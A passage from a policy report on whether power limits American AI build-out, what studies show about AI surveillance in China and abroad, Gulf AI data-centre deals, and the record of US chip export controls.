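The most common way to avoid the queue is to generate power on site with gas. Developers use converted jet engines, smaller industrial turbines, or piston engines like those on ships. Most cost $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, but a site needs more capacity than it uses because machines fail and need servicing. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a 200-megawatt data centre needs 26 engines of 11 megawatts each, a total of 286 megawatts. At that ratio, engines for Carnegie's 100-megawatt site would cost about $290 million at the top price. On-site power saves about a year, which is worth $543 million in the model, so it can pay for itself even with higher running costs. The owner can also keep the engines as backup once the site is connected to the grid.

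Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, take only weeks to install but cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt.

A data centre that generates its own power from gas can bypass the grid operator, but it still needs permits from other authorities. Air permits can take a year or more even in Texas. Liu reports that regulators in New Mexico blocked a permit for a gas pipeline to a large data centre, and that in September 2026 Oracle told the developer it would postpone its payments if the site was not running on time in 2028. Gas also does more damage to the climate than most alternatives. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, estimates that emissions linked to data centre expansion could exceed 460 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030.

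Solar panels with batteries need no fuel and avoid the turbine shortage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite research finding that they could compete with gas turbines on cost in sunny places such as the American Southwest and Spain. But they need a lot of land, and one developer told the researchers that permits were the main obstacle to building them. Google is combining 1.9 gigawatts of solar, wind and batteries beside a group of data centres in Minnesota.

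Cutting use at peak hours may be the cheapest method. Engineers size a grid for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Works in Progress cites a study which found that grids across most of the United States could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users disconnected for 22 hours a year, or 0.25 per cent of the time. Each interruption would last a few hours at most, so batteries could cover it. At $1,300 per kilowatt, enough batteries for a 100-megawatt site would cost about $130 million, less than the loss from a three-month delay.

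An owner without batteries would have to slow the computers down instead. Hyperdimensional's *out of thin air* accepts that AI users across the country might notice slower and less reliable service on very hot days, and considers the tradeoff well worth it. The US energy secretary's advisory board is more cautious. It said operators can move some requests to data centres in other regions when a local grid is under strain, but eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that the country would still need more firm power (power available at any hour). A national total of 76 gigawatts also does not help a site without an adequate power line.

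### Whether power will limit American AI

In 2025, Anthropic forecast that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2028, partly for training. The company expected a single training run for a leading model to need a five-gigawatt data centre in 2028. With a handful of companies competing, training would take 20 to 25 gigawatts, and serving users would take at least as much again.

So far the forecast looks reasonable, and possibly low. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would grow from Colossus 2's 946 megawatts in September 2026 to five gigawatts around September 2028. Epoch's estimate of 30 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2025 implies that the United States already had around 20.

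CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity was the tightest limit on American computing, and that large cloud companies could not get enough of it to run the chips they already had. American generating capacity had grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, but CSIS adjusted the total for how much each kind of plant can be relied on at peak demand. Under the largest American grid's factors, a gigawatt of coal counts as 0.84 gigawatts and a gigawatt of solar as 0.13, so replacing a coal plant takes more than six times its capacity in solar. The adjusted total had not grown, and CSIS concluded that every new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of reliable supply.

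That conclusion holds only for data centres that require full grid power at peak demand. A data centre that switches to batteries for 22 hours a year needs no new power plant for those hours. CSIS and Works in Progress therefore disagree more about how AI companies will behave than about the grid.

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 newsletter by four Epoch AI researchers (Ho, Edelman, You and Denain), argues instead that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. It appeared in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* series, which gives its authors' own views rather than a settled Epoch position. In April 2025, Epoch researchers had argued that companies would probably find the chips and money they needed but might run short of power by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

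The financial models give the December view considerable support. If saving a year is worth half a billion dollars to a 100-megawatt site, its owner can outbid almost anyone for turbines and can afford power that no ordinary factory would consider. CRA likewise concludes that power is not a significant constraint and that demand for AI products is more likely to limit growth. But CRA is too quick to infer from what buyers will pay that supply will be available. It also reports waits of nearly five years for gas turbines, and a high bid only moves a company up the waiting list. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* takes a position in between, finding that planned power plants look sufficient on paper, though with thin margins, and that generating capacity is not the critical bottleneck.

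The most recent forecasts are gloomier. According to Liu, Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and to fall 70 gigawatts short, or 33 after counting on-site power. Liu also cites Anthropic's share prospectus, which lists access to power as a business risk, but this is weaker evidence because companies list nearly every risk there. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports that Goldman Sachs also sees the grid becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. A gap of 33 gigawatts would delay about a third of the expected capacity. But the 76 gigawatts available to flexible users is more than twice that gap, and Liu does not say whether Morgan Stanley's estimate allows for it.

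Over the next two or three years, power seems likely to delay many American projects and make them more expensive without stopping the build-out. The 2030s are more worrying. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, calculates that if American AI data centres grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030, the same pace would take them to 500 by 2035, which would use more electricity than all American customers buy today. By Epoch's count, the starting figure is much too low. But if growth continued at the pace implied by 20 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's figure of 50 in 2028, it would still lead to more than 400 by 2035, which rented generators and a few hours of batteries could not supply.

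### If models become interchangeable

Andy Xie (2026), an economist in Shanghai, argues in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* that the price of electricity will decide the contest. He says Chinese developers have shown that making a good model is not very hard. He expects models to become as interchangeable as steel, so companies will have to compete on price, and the price will follow the largest cost, which he says is electricity. China would have the advantage because solar power there costs about two US cents per kilowatt-hour, provided companies build data centres beside the solar farms in the west.

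Xie may be right about the models, but electricity is not the largest cost. It takes less than 5 per cent of revenue in Carnegie's base case. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite an investment firm, New Street Research, which puts yearly depreciation on chips and servers at about seven times the electricity bill. Comparing the Horinger and Colossus 2 sites tests this directly. This table uses Xie's solar price for Horinger and Carnegie's American price for Colossus 2, leaves out cooling, and spreads all capital costs over four years.

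| Yearly cost of one H100-equivalent | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $370 | $560 |
| Chips, buildings and other capital | $19,750 | $8,000 |

Cheap power saves the Chinese site $190 a year, but its less efficient chips cost it nearly $12,000 more. Four years is too short a period for the buildings, but a longer one would not close a gap this large. The comparison also favors Xie's case, because his solar price excludes the batteries a site would need at night.

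Colossus 2's equipment would have to become about fourteen times cheaper, while using the same amount of power, for electricity to cost as much as the equipment. Xie's argument is stronger if the world has far more chips than customers need. Once a company has paid for its chips, it gains by running them at any price that covers electricity and other running costs. In a glut, prices could fall towards that level, and the companies with the cheapest power would survive longest. Chinese companies would be well placed in a price war, but they would first need enough chips to meet demand at home.

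## Studies of AI surveillance and authoritarian rule

Proponents fear that if an authoritarian state leads in AI, its methods of control will work better at home and spread abroad. Economists and political scientists have tested parts of this claim, mostly with Chinese data. They have good evidence that police buy surveillance technology in response to unrest, and weaker evidence that the technology prevents further unrest. They have almost no evidence about AI replacing the soldiers and workers a dictator depends on.

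### Why AI might strengthen a dictator

Dictators have trouble finding out who opposes them, because people who fear punishment hide their views. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) builds a theory on this problem. A successful protest usually needs a few committed organisers and many moderate sympathisers. A ruler who can't identify the organisers has to keep the moderates content with welfare and public services, which also benefit opponents. If the ruler can identify the organisers, arresting them is cheaper. Xu therefore predicts that better surveillance will lead to more political arrests and less welfare.

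AI makes it cheaper to identify people because software can match faces, track journeys and read messages, which would otherwise take many officers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed a large bureaucracy to watch people in person. Such a bureaucracy is expensive, and its members may turn against the ruler.

Some proponents also expect AI to free rulers from relying on other people. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that an effective army can become a rival centre of power, and that many authoritarian governments, including China's, spend as much on domestic security as on external defence. Aschenbrenner's prediction about robotic soldiers is part of this argument.

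| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Police buy AI after unrest | Measured in China |
| Surveillance leads to more political arrests | Measured in China, mostly with older technology |
| AI reduces later unrest | Measured in China, but imprecisely |
| Police forces hire fewer people | Measured in China |
| Imported AI keeps autocrats in power | A correlation among 44 countries |
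| AI replaces soldiers who might disobey | Prediction |
| AI replaces workers who might demand rights | Prediction |

### Political arrests under the Golden Shield

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield, a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase connected population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added networks of street cameras.

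Comparing heavily watched counties with other counties would be misleading, because police may install cameras where they already expect trouble. Xu instead used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in counties with the system − change in counties without it, over the same years

This removes national trends and permanent differences between counties. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is plausible because they followed similar trends beforehand.

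About 40 prefectures, the administrative level above counties, had completed the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Counties in the early group later spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts. A method that adjusts for each county's spending in the previous year gives 3.6 per cent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in the early group. The shortfall in welfare and public services was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so officials were probably not just moving money between the two budgets.

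Xu studied the cameras using 660 pilot counties that completed their systems in 2008, 2010 or 2012, and a database of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. The cameras added about 0.1 prisoners per county per year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. This is roughly 60 more recorded prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, though human rights groups surely miss many cases.

By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that police had already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. Another possibility is that the other counties had installed cameras by then, since the ministry intended the pilots as demonstrations for the whole country.

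These findings support the link between surveillance and repression, but are weak evidence that repression needs AI data centres. Chinese police completed the first phase with databases, scanners and keyword searches 17 years before Nvidia shipped its first H100 AI chip.

### Facial recognition and later protests

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) study facial recognition, a technology closer to today's AI. They combined data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in China from 2014 to 2020 with data on nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies in 28,023 of these contracts. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

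The researchers first asked whether unrest leads police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), police purchases of AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it.

Something else, such as a local economic shock, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore looked at unrest they could predict from the weather. Thunder may keep protesters at home, but it gives police no direct reason to buy facial-recognition software. If purchases also rise after weather-driven unrest, the unrest probably caused them. The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China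 that day.

This method gave an effect of about 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the first estimate, but the result depends on how the procedure randomly splits the data. Across 100 runs with different random starting points, the median effect was 0.24, which still supports the conclusion that unrest leads to purchases.

It is harder to find out whether the technology works. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. The researchers asked instead whether weather that encourages unrest has less effect where police already own more AI:

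unrest = a × AI already bought + b × favourable weather + c × (AI already bought × favourable weather) + other factors

If AI suppresses unrest, c should be negative. The researchers estimated b at 0.92 and c at −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI reduces the effect of the weather by a quarter. The margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about half. When police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the estimated reduction was more than half. Cameras without AI had no clear effect.

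Prefectures with more police AI may also differ in other ways, such as having more competent governments. If competence were the explanation, AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks should also have predicted less unrest, but it had no clear effect. Past unrest and the promotion prospects of local leaders did not explain the result either. The data on unrest come from news reports, so censorship could make a prefecture look calmer than it is. The effects were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, so censorship is a less likely explanation but still a possible one.

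Police departments that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. This is the best available evidence that AI reduces a ruler's dependence on other people. It falls short of the prediction about soldiers, because a department that hires fewer patrol officers still relies on the ones it has to make arrests.

The contracts also helped the companies. In the two years after winning its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm released about ten more software products, around half of them for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. To test whether political connections explained these gains, Beraja and colleagues compared these firms with others that had won non-security contracts in places with similar unrest. The firms with security contracts still generally produced more. The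 split between commercial and government products is approximate because the algorithm that sorted them was only 72 per cent accurate.

The researchers think the companies benefited from access to government data, such as street-camera footage, which they could reuse to develop other products. An authoritarian state may therefore gain an advantage in AI from surveillance, and more American data centres would not remove that advantage. But the researchers do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

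In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) use two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China to argue that public acceptance of surveillance depends on how intrusive a measure is and whether people know that the state intends it for control. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, they argue that people who feel watched follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched. Studies that cover only a few years could therefore exaggerate how much lasting control a government gains.

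### Who buys surveillance AI, and from whom

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Chinese methods of control spread abroad, using data on 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of these sales and American companies made 215. Because China exports large amounts of many goods, the paper compares these sales with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots.

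Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy bought surveillance AI 1.6 times from China and 2.4 times from the United States. The average autocracy or weak democracy bought it 2.2 times from China and 0.8 times from the United States. Relative to its other technology exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales showed no significant bias of this kind.

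The timing of imports suggests fairly strongly that some governments buy Chinese surveillance AI to control their populations. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it would import Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Its imports of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest, but its imports of other advanced Chinese technology and of American surveillance AI did not. Mature democracies did not import more Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest.

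It is much less clear whether the systems then weaken democracy. Election quality declined more in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese AI during periods of unrest. But the estimated association was slightly larger for imports of American AI, though less certain. Beraja and colleagues do not say that the technology caused the decline. A president determined to stay in power might buy cameras and harass the opposition as part of the same plan.

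They also report that only 1 of the 21 countries with above-median AI imports during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 with lower imports. This is weak evidence, because a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about one time in nine if imports made no difference.

The study relies on sales that companies or journalists made public, and the value is known for only about 5 per cent of them. American companies may be less willing to announce a sale to a dictator. The researchers got similar results for China when they left American exports out of the comparison. Of the 23 American companies in the data, three had published policies against such sales: IBM restricted them by type of government, Microsoft stopped selling to police departments, and Google stopped selling to governments altogether.

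### Surveillance by democracies

Democracies also use AI surveillance widely. Steven Feldstein compiled a global index for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) from news reports, company documents and academic work. He found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, with Chinese companies supplying 63 of them and American companies 32. Huawei alone supplied at least 50. The most widespread American suppliers were IBM (11 countries), Palantir (nine) and Cisco (six).

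According to the index, 51 per cent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Military spending predicted use better than the type of government did, since 40 of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets used it. The index records only whether a country has such systems, so a city with a few smart cameras counts the same as Xinjiang. The figures therefore don't show that democracies watch their citizens more. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* objects that the index misjudges how much more China uses the technology than Western democracies do, and reports that Feldstein corrected some entries in response.

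Feldstein updated the index in 2022 and extended it to 179 countries. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, he reports that 97 countries had AI surveillance, 52 of them democracies. The most worrying group may be the 67 countries he calls swing states, which hold elections but have weak courts or restricted media. Of these, 44 had the technology. In India, for example, police used facial recognition to track down protesters.

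Buying a surveillance system does not guarantee that it will work. Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in Punjab, the province around it, stayed level or rose over the next few years. People Feldstein consulted in the Philippines described Chinese equipment there as mostly "security theater". He also quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms abroad "thin to nonexistent". Since then, Beraja and colleagues have improved the evidence on who buys the systems more than the evidence on their effects.

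Many governments avoid relying on a single supplier. Saudi Arabia hired Huawei to build "safe cities" and Google and Microsoft to run cloud servers. It also bought facial-recognition cameras from Japan's NEC and mass surveillance systems from Britain's BAE. Pakistan paid the Canadian company Sandvine $18.5 million for a system to monitor internet traffic. If Chinese companies lost their lead, buyers like these could still get much of what they wanted from companies in democracies.

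### American technology in Chinese policing

American companies also helped equip China's police. Chinese political prisoners sued Cisco, alleging that its networking hardware helped the Golden Shield identify and track dissidents whom police later imprisoned. Feldstein reports that American and European companies exported AI surveillance tools to China, and some of these tools reached an organisation in Xinjiang.

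In September 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation based partly on leaked emails from a Chinese surveillance company. It concluded that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. In one example, IBM's agents in China sold police in Xinjiang software for finding connections between people. A former Chinese partner of IBM then developed its own product for the police. American technological leadership did not keep these tools from Chinese police, because American companies were selling them.

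Language models have made it possible to read far more of what people write. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for anti-China protests in Western countries. The users had asked ChatGPT for help with the tool's code and sales material, but the tool itself appeared to run on other models, including Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. In October 2025 OpenAI described another user who had asked for help with a proposal for comparing travel bookings with police records to flag Uyghurs and others considered high-risk.

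These cases show what some people wanted to build, but an AI company can't easily tell whether police ever used the results. They also show how hard it is for the leading country to keep its models out of such projects, because a company can ban an account but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### How much compute surveillance needs

Surveillance is a good reason to race for compute only if it needs a lot of compute, and searching for faces doesn't. Facial-recognition software commonly turns each face into a list of about 512 numbers and looks for the closest match. Comparing one face with the 30 million in a system like Heilongjiang's takes around 30 billion simple operations. An H100 chip can do about two million billion a second, so even at 1 per cent of its top speed, it could run more than 600 such searches a second. Finding the faces in live video takes more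 computation, but Chinese police were already doing this in the 2010s.

Reading messages takes more compute. Suppose that a government wants a language model to read 1,000 words a day from each of 1.4 billion people. Assume a fairly large model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, which needs about 300 billion operations per word, and chips that run at 30 per cent of their top speed:

chips needed = words per day × operations per word ÷ operations per chip per day = about 8,000 H100s

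That is less than half a per cent of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside China. By the same calculation, a dictator with 10 million subjects would need about 60 H100-equivalents, which a smuggler could supply. A much smaller model would probably be good enough.

Watching video in the same way would take far more chips. If the model examined one image a second from each of 100 million cameras, and each image took as much computation as about 170 words of text, it would need around 8 million H100s, more than four times China's supply. Police could reduce this to about 140,000 by checking each camera once a minute, or by using simpler software to select the images worth examining. A chip shortage could therefore limit the most ambitious forms of surveillance, but it would not prevent the kinds whose effects researchers have measured.

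### Whether a democratic lead would help

Even where surveillance needs a lot of compute, a ruler's power over citizens depends on how much compute the ruler has, not on how much another country has. If the United States doubled its computing capacity and China's stayed the same, Chinese police could still do everything they did before. Fear of repression is therefore a better argument for export controls, which reduce the number of chips that reach an authoritarian government, than for building American data centres. Building more of them could indirectly reduce China's supply by using up scarce chips and memory, but export controls already keep most of the best ones from Chinese buyers.

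Proponents can reply that a lead helps democracies compete for customers abroad. A government that wants cameras to catch thieves might buy an American system with legal safeguards if it is as good and as cheap as a Chinese one. This argument is reasonable for countries that haven't decided how they will use the technology, such as many of Feldstein's swing states. It is less convincing for a government that buys surveillance to suppress protests, since safeguards would make the product less useful to it. The benefit also depends on American companies refusing some customers, and three out of 23 had promised to do so.

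The case for a lead is stronger if AI can do the work of armies and labour forces. Searching a database of faces takes one chip, but running millions of artificial workers could take millions of chips. An autocrat without enough of them would have to keep relying on people, who can strike, desert or refuse to shoot. This part of the argument has the clearest connection to compute, but nobody has been able to test it. Today's facial-recognition studies offer little evidence about whether a ruler could do without soldiers, and proponents who cite Xinjiang in support of this prediction are combining a claim about surveillance with a claim about replacing people.

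### Limits on democracies' own use

The Carnegie Endowment index concludes that the quality of a country's government is the most important factor in whether it will use surveillance for repression. People in democracies can resist repression through courts, a free press and elections in ways that people in China cannot.

These protections have often arrived late. American agencies monitored and harassed civil rights activists and Native American organisations before Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. Congress restricted the collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the government's surveillance. Some local governments have acted earlier. Portland, Oregon, for example, banned facial recognition. But Feldstein found that officials often install new surveillance systems before the public can debate them.

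In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued. A company's terms protect citizens only while no other supplier will do the work. A country could pass a law against mass domestic surveillance without building any data centres, and that law would bind every supplier and agency.

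## Cases of exported AI infrastructure and chip controls

Proponents fear that Chinese AI infrastructure will spread repression and hope that American infrastructure will spread something better. In both cases, they assume that data centres and models carry their builder's political values. Many also expect whichever country supplies the chips or hosts the data centres to gain lasting influence. The Persian Gulf is a good place to test these ideas because American companies are helping monarchies there build some of the largest AI sites outside the United States.

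### The Gulf deals

In May 2025 Donald Trump and the president of the UAE attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology.

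The United States approved the chip exports in stages. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a state-owned Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Under the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". At about two kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would use only about a third of the Abu Dhabi campus's first 200 megawatts.

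In July 2026 the department went much further and stopped requiring licences for the Emirati government, G42 and American companies in the country to import AI chips (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The department cited the UAE's help in that year's war with Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there, worth more than $1 trillion. These are ordinary reasons for rewarding an ally, and they don't depend on its form of government.

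The department also promised to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati state. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The connection gives other governments a reason to doubt that shared values decide who gets chips, though it doesn't prove that money influenced the rule.

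Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that in December 2026 Khazna, G42's data centre company, finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and started commissioning them. Those 200 megawatts are 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity.

Saudi Arabia is further behind. The Saudi AI company Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than six by 2034, but all the kingdom's data centres together had only 467 megawatts in early 2026 (Hancock, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, 2026). In October the company announced another 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Saudi Arabia does not have the UAE's favoured export status. An analyst Hancock quotes thinks Humain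 is courting outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington.

### Democratic AI in a monarchy

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. Those agencies would presumably include the police and the intelligence services. The only apparent reason to call this "democratic AI" is the nationality of the companies that supply it.

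An American supplier could in principle limit how the agencies use AI. OpenAI, for example, can refuse to let a customer use its models for surveillance. But enforcing such a rule against a government that hosts one of the company's biggest sites would be much harder than banning an anonymous account. The American government's conditions on security and reporting seem designed mainly to keep chips from reaching China. They would not stop an Emirati agency from using the chips to read its own citizens' messages.

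Proponents reply that the UAE would otherwise buy from China. Its rulers have the money and the will to buy AI from someone, and a Chinese supplier would presumably scrutinize them less. Proponents also value the UAE's promise, made as part of the deal, to cut its AI ties with Beijing.

But China could not have supplied this campus in 2025. The 35,000 chips approved for the UAE had half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire also found no evidence of a Chinese-owned data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. The reply is stronger for software, since a Gulf ministry could run a free Chinese model on chips from anywhere. It will also get stronger if Chinese chip production grows.

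The weakness of the Chinese alternative undermines the reply in another way. If G42 could get that many chips only from the United States, Washington had a great deal of bargaining power. It used that power to change the UAE's relations with China and to attract investment. It could also have asked for limits on domestic surveillance, but neither the Commerce Department's statement nor the terms Reuters reported include any.

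### What the war with Iran did

American and Israeli forces began striking Iran in February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American troops, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. The site's location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

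By September Emirati officials were redesigning the project, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The first gigawatt would stay where it was, with extra protection. The rest, originally planned for the same 26-square-kilometre campus, would probably be split among sites across the country. Officials were considering drone and missile interceptors, underground buildings, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Khazna's completion of the first buildings before the end of the year supports that claim for the first 200 megawatts. Spreading out the remaining four gigawatts would make them harder to destroy, but each site would need its own power supply and defences. That could slow construction, and speed has been the UAE's main attraction for developers.

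Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold in price, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring all of Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion, assuming insurers would sell that much cover. In their scenario of a short war, with a six-month delay and a much lower premium, a data centre in the UAE goes from being worth 3.5 per cent more than an American one to 1.7 per cent less. They warn that good data on the war's effects are scarce.

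The war made the Gulf a worse place to put a data centre, but it also made the UAE a more valuable ally to the United States, which loosened its chip rules for the country four months after the strikes on Amazon. Companies that build where they can get chips may therefore build more in a dangerous region than they would have based on cost and safety alone.

### OpenAI for Countries and Chinese exports

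OpenAI offers governments data centres in their own countries and a customised version of ChatGPT for their citizens through OpenAI for Countries, a programme it coordinates with the American government. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) describes the customers as governments that want to build AI "on democratic rails" and contrasts the programme with China's "autocratic version" of AI. The paper sets no conditions for these governments on elections, courts or surveillance. Customising the chatbot could mean teaching it the local language and health system, or removing subjects that a government dislikes.

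Chinese companies export several kinds of infrastructure, and the suppliers keep very different amounts of control over them.

| Export | Who usually runs it | What the supplier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Network equipment | A local telecommunications company | Supply or withhold repairs, parts and software updates |
| Cloud services | The supplier | Cut off the customer, raise prices, and possibly read the customer's data |
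| Open-weight models | Anyone who downloads them | Publish a better version, but not recall the old one |
| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI and its local partners | Update or withdraw the model, and restrict its uses |

An open-weight model is probably the export most likely to carry political values literally, because a model trained to avoid criticism of the Communist Party may avoid it in Nairobi as well. But it gives the developer very little leverage, because users can retrain it and run it on their own machines, where the developer never sees their conversations. OpenAI's programme gives the supplier much more control. A government concerned about dependence on foreigners therefore has more reason to worry about a hosted American service than about a downloaded Chinese model, though a Chinese cloud service would raise the same problem.

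Data access depends on law as well as technology. China's intelligence law requires companies to help its security agencies. American law can also compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Unlike a Chinese company, an American company can usually challenge the order in an independent court, but this protects foreign customers only as far as American judges are willing to protect them.

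The best evidence on what happens after a country adopts foreign infrastructure comes from surveillance systems. Imports during unrest were associated with declining election quality, whether the systems were Chinese or American. Those data end in 2021 and are of little help in assessing chatbots or large computing clusters. Stargate UAE's first buildings are only now entering service, so it is too early to look for a similar effect there. Researchers would struggle even to establish who uses open-weight models, since nobody has to register a copy.

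A proper test would compare countries that bought the infrastructure with similar ones that did not, looking at data laws, official demands for user data and political arrests before and after adoption. Purchases by individual governments suggest that the buyer's intentions matter more than the seller's nationality. Saudi Arabia, for example, has bought from both Chinese and American companies and has remained an absolute monarchy.

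### Four years of chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales to China of AI chips that match or exceed the capability of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip. According to McGuire, the ban is meant to keep China from amassing enough chips to develop or run advanced AI on a large scale. Separate controls, some shared by other countries, limit sales of chipmaking machines. The rules have changed direction several times.

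| Date | Change | Effect on access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington bans sales of A100-class chips to China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | It restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with tiers of licences for the whole world | Tighter, on paper |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce that rule | Looser |
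| April to July 2025 | It blocks sales of the weaker H20 to China, then allows them again | No lasting change |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | It opens the way for sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese companies | Looser |
| July 2026 | It removes most licence requirements for AI chips going to the UAE | Looser |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote access by Chinese companies and exports to five more countries | Tighter |

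McGuire's best evidence that the controls slowed China comes from Huawei's plans. The chips Huawei scheduled for 2026 have less processing power than its best chip of 2025, and it does not expect to make a chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, still uses a generation of technology that Nvidia last used for the A100. DeepSeek's researchers have repeatedly called a lack of compute their biggest constraint.

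The chip controls appear to have cut China's share of the world's AI compute by roughly half. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Since 2022, about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to China, including smuggled and Chinese-made chips. The comparison is rough because revenue and compute are different measures, and Nvidia used to earn much of its revenue from chips for video games. Earlier comparisons of the two countries' models suggest that such a cut limits how much AI China can use more than it limits the quality of China's best models.

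Part of that effect comes from the controls on chipmaking machines, without which Chinese factories could have replaced many of the missing Nvidia chips. But enforcement has been patchy. TSMC made nearly three million processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in violation of the controls, so some of China's apparent progress in manufacturing came from chips made in Taiwan.

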